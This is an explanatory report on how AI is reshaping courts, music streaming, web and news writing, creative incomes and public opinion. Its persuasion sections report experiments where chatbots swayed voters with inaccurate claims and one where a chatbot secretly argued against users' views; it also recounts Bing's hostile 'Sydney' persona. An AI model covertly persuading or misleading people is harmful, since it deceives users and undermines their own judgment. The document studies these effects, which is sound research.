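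Many judges have already tried AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of the respondents had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (about 16 percent). One in three let their staff use AI, one in five formally banned it, and about one in four had no official policy. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and AI use has probably grown in the year since the survey.

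Shah and Levy write that national guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI. The courts' administrative office has described its interim guidance more mildly, as a caution against delegating decisions to AI. Some AI-assisted drafts have still been issued as orders. In 2025, Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew orders full of errors, and later told a senator that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes. A self-represented person might not have, and no one would have noticed an error-free order that followed the AI's reasoning.

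Using AI to sort cases could affect more people than using it for drafting. Judges are supposed to read self-represented complaints generously and look for a valid claim behind clumsy wording. If a court tested an AI tool by how often it predicted judges' decisions, a tool that recommended dismissing every self-represented case would be correct about 63 percent of the time, yet it would reject every valid claim. The court would need to know how many valid claims the tool missed, and past rulings can't fully show this because judges miss some too.

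In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. If both sides agree to use it, the AI analyses the documents and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it. A faster decision could help a small builder who can't wait a year for payment. But arbitrators' decisions don't bind later courts and are often confidential. If slow courts push more disputes into arbitration, judges will have fewer chances to develop the law in public, and companies that frequently arbitrate will know more about past decisions than their opponents.

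State courts are still deciding which uses of AI to allow. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member committee to study how AI could streamline court work without harming accuracy, fairness or judicial independence.

### The stalled federal rules on AI evidence

The main US effort to write national court rules on AI deals with evidence. An expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable, but the rules are less clear when a non-expert presents the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, which no rule directly forbids.

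A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards for experts to machine-generated evidence. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to move ahead with it. Some commenters had said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors and others were already using AI evidence without experts. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI, require advance notice and make an expert necessary in all but exceptional cases.

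The committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images, but held it in reserve. Under the draft, a person who claimed that a video was fake would first have to produce some evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the video was probably real. The committee saw little urgency, because only 15 judges in a survey had reported dealing with the problem. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, puts the number surveyed at nearly 1,000.

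Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether either rule was needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so witnesses generally couldn't repeat what a chatbot told them, just as they generally can't repeat what another person told them. The committee doubts that the present hearsay rule applies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

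Galanter's repeat players can influence these rules as well as the cases. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, called Rule 707 too broad. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for companies and their defence lawyers, sent the committee *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a list of questions for the symposium. Someone who sues once in a lifetime has little reason to take part in rulemaking. Neither draft rule covers AI-written complaints or judges' own use of AI, so even if the committee adopted both drafts, local rules and individual judges' policies would still govern those uses.

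## Is AI-made media displacing human creators?

AI's production share can grow very quickly in media because almost anyone can publish a song, an article or a picture, whereas a lawsuit needs someone to bring it and a regulation needs an official to approve it. Whether AI displaces human creators also depends on its attention share and on the share of creators' income that AI-made works take. These three measures can differ widely. Musicians lose almost no income to a million AI songs that nobody plays, but a composer could lose a month's rent if a single AI jingle replaces a commission.

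The best data come from music, because streaming services can count both uploads and plays. Since January 2025, the French service Deezer has used a tool that detects tracks made entirely by AI programs such as Suno and Udio, and it publishes the results.

### AI's share of new music

At first, about 10 percent of the tracks Deezer received each day were fully AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The share passed half on peak days in June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives daily numbers for some of the months in between. Together, these figures can be used to estimate how many tracks Deezer received that were not fully AI-made.

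| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Just over 50% at the peak | 90,000 |

The number of tracks not counted as AI-made barely changes (last column). AI's share grew because AI tracks were added to the others, and there is no clear sign that people released less music. Some of the other tracks may be partly AI-made, since Deezer counts a track as AI-made only if AI made all of it.

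Other services report similar shares. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that Tidal, a smaller service, found that 43 percent of the tracks it received over 90 days in autumn 2026 were wholly AI-made. *Dream machine* (2026), an analysis of the creative economy, cites a figure of 56.9 percent for new independent songs in China.

Much of this music is uploaded to collect royalties from fake plays rather than to reach listeners. Streaming services usually pay royalties from a shared pot, in proportion to plays. A fraudster can upload thousands of AI songs and have bots play each one a small number of times. One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million scheme of this kind. Before AI, the fraudster would have needed thousands of real recordings, so cheap production removed one of the main obstacles.

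### How much of it do people hear?

Fully AI-made tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalogue. If 85 percent were also fraudulent in 2026, genuine listening to AI music made up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on Deezer.

That share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its editors' playlists and automatic recommendations, which the company gives as the reason so few people hear them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, and announces a switch that will also let users hide AI music from their searches.

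In an April 2026 interview, Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but that they made up less than 0.5 percent of usage. AppleInsider's report on the interview describes Apple's disclosure rules and fraud penalties but no general exclusion from recommendations. If Apple had no such exclusion, people mostly ignored AI music even when the service didn't hide it. But human editors strongly influence what people discover on Apple Music, and they may have had the same effect as Deezer's rule. Music Business Worldwide reports that Tencent Music's chief executive also said the company was not aware of big changes in how much people listened to original songs.

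Individual AI acts can become popular when a service recommends them. In 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted millions of streams in a few weeks while posing as human. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that the band's songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The case shows that listeners won't necessarily reject AI music if they come across it without a label. It doesn't show how well an average AI track would do, because nobody hears about the ones that Spotify recommended without success.

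Spotify changed its policy in August 2026. It announced a badge for "AI personas", meaning artists who don't exist, and said it would keep their music out of its playlists and recommendations. Complete Music Update's *Spotify to start labelling “AI personas”* (2026) points out that people who profit from such personas now have a reason to hide them, though Spotify plans to look for undeclared ones. According to Spotify, the badge describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A real person who releases fully AI-made songs under their own name would therefore not need the badge.

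Listening figures for AI-made music are low, but many people have some in their playlists. Deezer reported in November 2026 that of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a separate survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't show how many people were mistaken, but many probably were.

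One AI track in a large collection doesn't take much attention, however. Suppose everyone has saved 500 songs, and each song has the same small chance *p* of being AI-made. The share of people with at least one AI song is then:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

This comes to 57 percent when *p* is about 1 in 600. So most people could have an AI song in their playlists even if AI made only a tiny fraction of their saved music.

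Listeners find AI songs hard to recognise. In a 2025 test for Deezer, Ipsos played people two AI songs and one human one, and 97 percent couldn't tell which were which. If they had to classify all three correctly, random guessing would have succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent succeeded, which suggests that people weren't merely guessing and that many took the AI songs for human ones.

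People still say they care who made the music. In the 2026 survey, 80 percent wanted labels on AI music and 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-made tracks. Deezer sells its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits from such answers. But Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes an independent survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music also fell, although about a third of people were indifferent. Deezer and Tidal already label fully AI-made music, so their listeners can avoid it. Labels might reduce listening to AI music on services that don't have them.

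### What happens to musicians' pay?

Suppose a service divides €100 million among tracks according to their streams, and AI tracks have 2 percent of the streams, the middle of Deezer's range. If every stream counts, AI tracks earn €2 million. If the service excludes 85 percent of their streams as fraudulent, they earn about €0.3 million.

| Situation | AI tracks receive | Everyone else receives |
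|---|---|---|
| The service pays for every stream | €2 million | €98 million |
| It strikes out 85% of AI streams as fraud | About €0.3 million | About €99.7 million |
| It pays nothing for AI tracks | €0 | €100 million |
| AI tracks attract 20% of genuine listening | €20 million | €80 million |

This calculation leaves out the number of AI uploads. If uploads doubled while plays stayed the same, musicians would lose no royalties, although new artists might be harder to find. At the current level of listening, most of the possible loss comes from fraud, which services have their own reasons to fight. The hypothetical case in the last row would be much more serious, and harder to object to because people would be choosing the music.

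Some AI acts already earn money. Hot Press reported in 2025 that songs by Xania Monet, an AI-made singer, had earned an estimated €42,800 or more in less than two months. An independent music company had signed the act after a bidding war in which one label allegedly offered up to $3 million. The song earnings are a good income for one act but a tiny part of what the music industry pays out.

Forecasts by creators' organisations are much more alarming. CISAC, which represents the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in the outcome, and revenue "at risk" may not be lost. Nothing in the streaming data so far suggests a loss of that size, which would require something like the last row of the table or large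 losses outside streaming. Losses outside streaming could happen without affecting Deezer's figures, since a company that replaces a composer with AI for its adverts may never upload the music to a streaming service.

### Tidal's ban and the cost of mistakes

Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-made music in June 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*). In November, it announced that it would start removing such music on 9 December. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, had banned it in January. Deezer deletes only AI tracks that attract fraud or go six months without a play.

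Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music will take little away from its listeners. Lockgroove's *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (2026) reports that 96 percent of the roughly 27 million tracks with Tidal's AI tag had no plays in three months. The other 4 percent is more than a million tracks, so some people will lose songs they play. The 96 percent figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for obscure human artists, many of whom also have no listeners.

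Detection errors could also lead platforms to remove songs by human musicians. Tidal reportedly uses a detector from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive says it wrongly flags less than 0.02 percent of human tracks. The tagged tracks make up 6.3 percent of the catalogue, which leaves about 400 million others. If Tidal scanned all of them and the error rate were as high as 0.02 percent, it would wrongly flag about 80,000 tracks. Lockgroove found no description of an appeals process in reports of the ban. Deezer claims a lower error rate of less than 0.01 percent. An artist whose song is wrongly flagged there loses recommendations at first, and Deezer may also delete the song if nobody plays it for six months.

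### Web pages, news and books

Text is harder to measure than music. Audio from an AI program contains traces that software can find, but text detectors rely on habits of style that people sometimes share. If a detector catches a share *d* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, and it flags a share *f* of all pages, then the true AI share is:

(f − e) / (d − e)

A detector's errors matter more when few pages are AI-made. If a detector that catches 90 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 4 percent of human ones flags 25 percent of all pages, the true AI share is about 24 percent. If it flags only 5 percent, the true share is about 1.2 percent, and people made most of the flagged pages.

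*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for the web as a whole. The researchers ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and used a more elaborate version of this correction. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, to help estimate how often each detector was wrong. They also let the error rates vary by language, type of site and length. This mattered because one detector caught only about 15 percent of the AI text in a test in languages other than English, so they used it only for English pages.

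In August 2026, about 24 percent of the web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. These figures include old pages, so the share among new pages is probably higher. Graphite, a marketing firm, has estimated AI's share of new English-language articles at about half. That share rose sharply at first, but Visokay and colleagues note that it stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

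AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of hairdressers, dog walkers and roofing contractors. It appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in this outermost group and 11.6 percent in the most central group, which includes Yahoo, Harvard and the European Union. Links are an imperfect guide to readership, but this pattern suggests that here too, AI makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is produced. The figures are also weak evidence of displacement, because they would include a hairdresser who asks a chatbot to improve a website's text, and few hairdressers would have hired a writer.

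AI use in news is more directly linked to jobs. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9 percent were partly or fully AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human articles, the true figure would be closer to 8 percent. AI text was more common in small local papers and on subjects such as the weather. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 94 percent of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI. The detector can't show whether a local paper used AI to replace a reporter or to cover something that nobody had been covering since it dismissed its reporters years earlier.

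Well-known newspapers also print AI text, mostly in their opinion pages. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the bylines of prominent public figures. These authors saved time and kept their readers and their space in the paper, so AI may have displaced their assistants but not the authors themselves.

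Researchers can look for AI's effect on book publishing by counting new titles, which doesn't require detecting AI-written text. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available, while average quality fell. The count can't show which books AI wrote, but little else could explain so large an increase.

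AI may have gained the most attention in video. In late 2025, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it. AI had made 104 of them, or 21 percent. The account had no viewing history, so the figure may not apply to regular viewers. AI's share was still far higher than on Deezer, where recommendations contain almost no AI music.

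### What happened to people who sell creative work?

To estimate whether human creators would have earned more without AI works, researchers compare creative work that AI can do with similar work that it can't, before and after a new AI tool appears. Counting AI works isn't enough to show this.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a large online marketplace for images in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). After the marketplace allowed AI images, the total number of images for sale rose steeply and customers bought more, but fewer human artists took part and the number of human-made images fell. This is displacement in production as well as in income, which hasn't shown up in Deezer's figures. The difference may be that someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure will take any good one, whereas many music fans follow particular artists.

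Freelance markets show losses too. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared job advertisements on a large freelance website. In the eight months after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21 percent relative to work that depends more on manual skills. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators were released.

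*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, tracked individual freelancers on the website Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in writing-related work got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The drop in job advertisements was larger, perhaps because it also reflects clients who stopped using freelancers. Freelancers with excellent records were not spared, and the best may even have lost more than others.

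Salaried workers seem to have fared better, at least at first. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys with Danish employment records for 11 occupations, including journalism and marketing, and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by 2024. Employers can't end a salaried job as easily as clients can stop commissioning a freelancer, so the effects may take longer to appear. All of these studies are good evidence that AI can take income from human creators, but they concern much weaker AI than people can use at the end of 2026, so their figures may be too low for today.

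### What does lost income do to influence?

Income gives creators time to learn. An illustrator might spend several years drawing menus and birthday cards before a publisher hires her to illustrate a children's book. If AI is used for the menus and cards instead, people with savings or a well-paid partner can still practise, but others may give up. Children would then grow up with books by a narrower range of people, even if the number of human-made books stayed the same.

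Deezer's figures are somewhat reassuring, because they show that people have kept uploading tens of thousands of tracks a day during the AI boom. Most musicians earn very little from streaming, so many people are evidently willing to make music for little or no money. But a decline in musical training would take years to show up in these figures, because someone who decides against music school in 2026 might not have released a first album until the 2030s anyway.

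Reporting depends on pay more than songwriting does. AI can turn the regulator's press release about the lead rule into an article, but someone has to attend the hearing and ask the retired chemist what is wrong with the test. Few people would do that every week without pay. If a local paper stopped employing reporters to do this, the parents would find it harder to reach other residents, however many articles the paper published.

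Creators are also paid because someone needs their work, and that need gives them implicit influence. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, the studios could have waited until the strikers ran out of money. The writers would then have lost their say over their wages and other matters, including their ability to refuse a script they considered dishonest.

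Some of the income from AI works still goes to people, who may be creators themselves. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words that Xania Monet sings and uses Suno to turn them into songs. Deezer's categories treat such a track as AI music, but Jones may have more influence over culture than before, because her poems reach a much larger audience. She might once have hired session musicians and singers, who now have less influence.

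In January 2025, the US Copyright Office distinguished between these contributions. People own the copyright in words they wrote themselves, and can own it in their creative arrangement of AI material or their changes to it. Instructions to an AI are generally not enough for copyright, because they leave too many choices to the machine. Many listeners make a similar distinction. In the Ipsos survey that Wendel describes, 45 percent thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 percent thought it unacceptable for the artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement.

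Copyright law decides who owns a song, but not who influenced it. To judge a person's influence, one can ask how the song would have differed if they had wanted something else. If Jones had written about another subject, the song would have had different words and perhaps a different mood. Someone who asks for "a sad country song" chooses the mood and genre, but the melody and story would probably have been the same whoever typed the request. Someone who uploads 1,000 three-minute songs in a day can't have heard them all, since that would take 50 hours.

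## How does AI change what people say, believe and pass on?

A culture changes when people start to hum different tunes, repeat different sayings or give their neighbours different advice. Adding new songs that nobody plays has little effect. Cultural selection is the process by which people copy some ideas, styles and practices more than others, so that those become common. It requires only variation, copying and some reason why people copy one version more than another.

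Suppose two pieces of advice about lead pipes are going around the parents' town. One is to run the tap for a few minutes before drinking, which flushes out water that has been standing in the pipe. The other is to boil the water, which doesn't remove lead. If the two start out equally common and people pass on the flushing advice 10 percent more often than the boiling advice in each round of retelling, flushing makes up 72 percent of the advice after ten rounds. This can happen without anyone planning it, but the better advice won't always spread more. People might repeat the boiling advice more often because boiling kills germs, which makes the advice sound right.

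### Why ideas have needed people

Books and broadcasts could carry an idea further than speech, but a person still had to write it down, choose it and care about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe people as the hosts of culture and argue that culture's dependence on people protected them. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because the communities that used them did well. A belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful a surviving idea could be.

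The limit was loose. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for about a thousand years without destroying the families that practised it. So the need for human hosts may have ruled out the most destructive ideas, but it didn't make culture serve people well.

AI can now take part at every stage, by writing new versions of an idea, ranking what people see, summarising it and passing it on to other AI systems. An idea might then spread because AI reproduces it easily, and survive even if it harms the people who believe it. Suppose people still pass on the flushing advice 10 percent more often, but AI systems pass on the boiling advice 30 percent more often, perhaps because it appears on more web pages. The two spread equally fast when AI does a quarter of the retelling. Above that share, the boiling advice spreads faster, even while people still do most of the retelling.

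This example leaves out people's influence over AI. Developers train models on people's ratings, customers can switch to another product, and a company can correct bad advice once someone reports it. But these choices mostly affect whole products, and someone who likes an assistant may never learn what advice it gives other people about boiling water.

### The Sydney persona

Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an example of a cultural pattern that AI helped to spread. Sydney was a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and gave emotional, defensive and sometimes hostile replies. Users posted their conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could adopt the same persona after a few lines of instructions. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this.

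The Sydney case proves little. People did much of the copying because they found the conversations funny or alarming. A model that has read about Sydney can imitate it, but it can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, and Kulveit and colleagues don't compare Sydney with other famous characters. They also say the actual harms were small. Once companies decided they didn't want the persona in their products, they were largely able to suppress it, so people still controlled which version survived.

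### Can chatbots change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experimental study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 responses from three experiments in Britain. Each person rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

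The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to provide evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had also found no clear gain from tailoring. They found none from interaction either, whereas in the British study a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message.

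How a company trains a model after its first, general training also made a large difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from 100 times as much computing power. The researchers also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and having a second model pick the most persuasive. This made it about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so models this persuasive aren't limited to the largest companies.

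Across the whole study, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use evidence. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model asked for more and more evidence eventually runs out of true claims.

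A companion study in *Nature* tested whether chatbots could win votes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Similar experiments followed in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), the chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts.

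By 2026, AI was also more persuasive than professionals in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also outperformed professional fundraisers for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to the fundraisers.

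Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The people it talked to could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

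All these experiments paid people to discuss politics, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for three months. For the last eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

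Secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, secret persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The AI had few chances to make the secret arguments, and 40 percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned in eight weeks. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. This study is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics through everyday chat, though it covers only one policy over two months.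 A one-point shift could still decide a very close vote, but the study was too small to distinguish a one-point shift from no shift.

### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Persuasion pushes people towards a position that someone chose. AI could also make people more alike without anyone intending it, if millions of them took suggestions from the same few models.

In an early experiment, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The added similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and the parts people wrote themselves remained just as varied.

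Who supplies the idea seems to matter most. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers invented metaphors. Some worked alone, some got ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and had AI polish the explanation. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others, so a higher score means less variety.

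| Who wrote the metaphors | No AI | AI polishes | AI supplies ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, and non-native speakers lost their clear lead in variety. When AI polished the writing, the metaphors hardly changed, but the explanations became more alike in style. Independent judges rated people who used AI's ideas as more creative. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the suggestions, even though the group ended up with a narrower range of ideas.

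Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time, so two people who each asked a randomly chosen model would both get "oak" about nine times in ten. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Word frequency on the web doesn't explain this concentration. On average, the models gave their favourite answer 63 percent of the time, while a program that picked from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is on the web would have given it only 12 percent of the time.

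Some claims about the sameness of AI answers go further than the evidence. A 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and also found many other images, including pickpockets and glaciers. They found that the earlier paper's standard would count 20 to 32 percent of answers expressing different ideas as alike. Still, 80.5 percent of the metaphors in their test used a river. Changing the instructions produced more variety, so people can get less typical answers if they think to ask for them.

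People also appear to be adopting AI's characteristic words in speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined 737,083 hours of podcasts and found a surge in words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", after its release. In a related laboratory test, people who had a short chat with AI increased their use of the words it had introduced by 36 percentage points when they later spoke freely. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but one model talks to millions of people rather than the few dozen a talkative friend influences.

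*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a smaller rise in the use of these words in unscripted conversation, and warned that some of them were probably becoming popular anyway. To separate AI's influence from the existing trend, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI text each of them read. Even if AI caused the rise, people who say "delve" more often haven't necessarily changed their beliefs.

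### What does AI leave out when it retells something?

A story may pass through several AI systems before anyone reads it. One might summarise a council meeting, another turn the summary into an article, and a third condense the article for a reader's phone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested longer chains of this kind. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which got the same instruction, and continued this for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

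One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 details survived. The city's name always survived, but most quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few steps. Doubts disappeared faster than the claims they qualified, so a cost that was "likely to increase" could become one that was certain to increase. Only 1 percent of the people who read the final version could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan.

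The chains also removed some of the disagreement from texts. A text about data privacy began with three points of view and ended, on average, with fewer than one. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the two that people tend to find more persuasive kept 25 percent of their content and the other two kept 14 percent. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well, so the models showed little political bias. But a less persuasive argument can still be valid and important. In a text about allowing apartment buildings, one of the less persuasive arguments was that residents should have a say in the decision.

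Angry and anxious messages mostly kept their tone while AI systems passed them to one another. Their tone changed when the researchers finally asked the model to share the text with a human reader. The proportion of anxious messages that still read as anxious fell from 96 to 27 percent, and most of the others became hopeful. If parents wrote to their council that they were frightened for their children, councillors who read a hopeful summary might think the matter could wait.

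Readers remembered less of the library story when they read an AI's retelling, answering 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the original. In a test with texts about artificial sweeteners, people rated the retold versions as more credible than the originals. Retelling did not change readers' support for the library plan or, in another test, for inviting a controversial speaker to a university. AI summaries may therefore leave people less informed without shifting their opinions in any particular direction.

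These results come from one model, and the instruction to share "the important parts" invited it to shorten the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran no human chains for comparison, and people are known to drop details and sources when they retell a story. But other experiments also found that text changes as AI passes it on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that chains of AI translation often distorted a text more as they grew longer or involved more languages and models. In a preliminary test in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 AI agents kept the word "magic" almost to the end but lost "learn" within the first few steps.

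### AI as a go-between

Search engines already put AI summaries between readers and writers. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Chatbots also replace some searches. Hundreds of millions of people use them each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, and some of their conversations are about politics.

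AI has also begun to write reference works. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles that its chatbot Grok had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers could suggest corrections but couldn't edit the articles themselves. This gives xAI and its model much of the influence over the text that, on Wikipedia, is shared by thousands of volunteers who argue over the wording in public.

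Musk's social network X uses AI differently in its Community Notes, which are short corrections attached to misleading posts. Since July 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes, but a note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. AI adds to the variety of notes, but people still select which ones appear. This works as long as the raters have time to check the facts and do so. The persuasion experiments suggest a real danger that they will instead approve whatever reads well.

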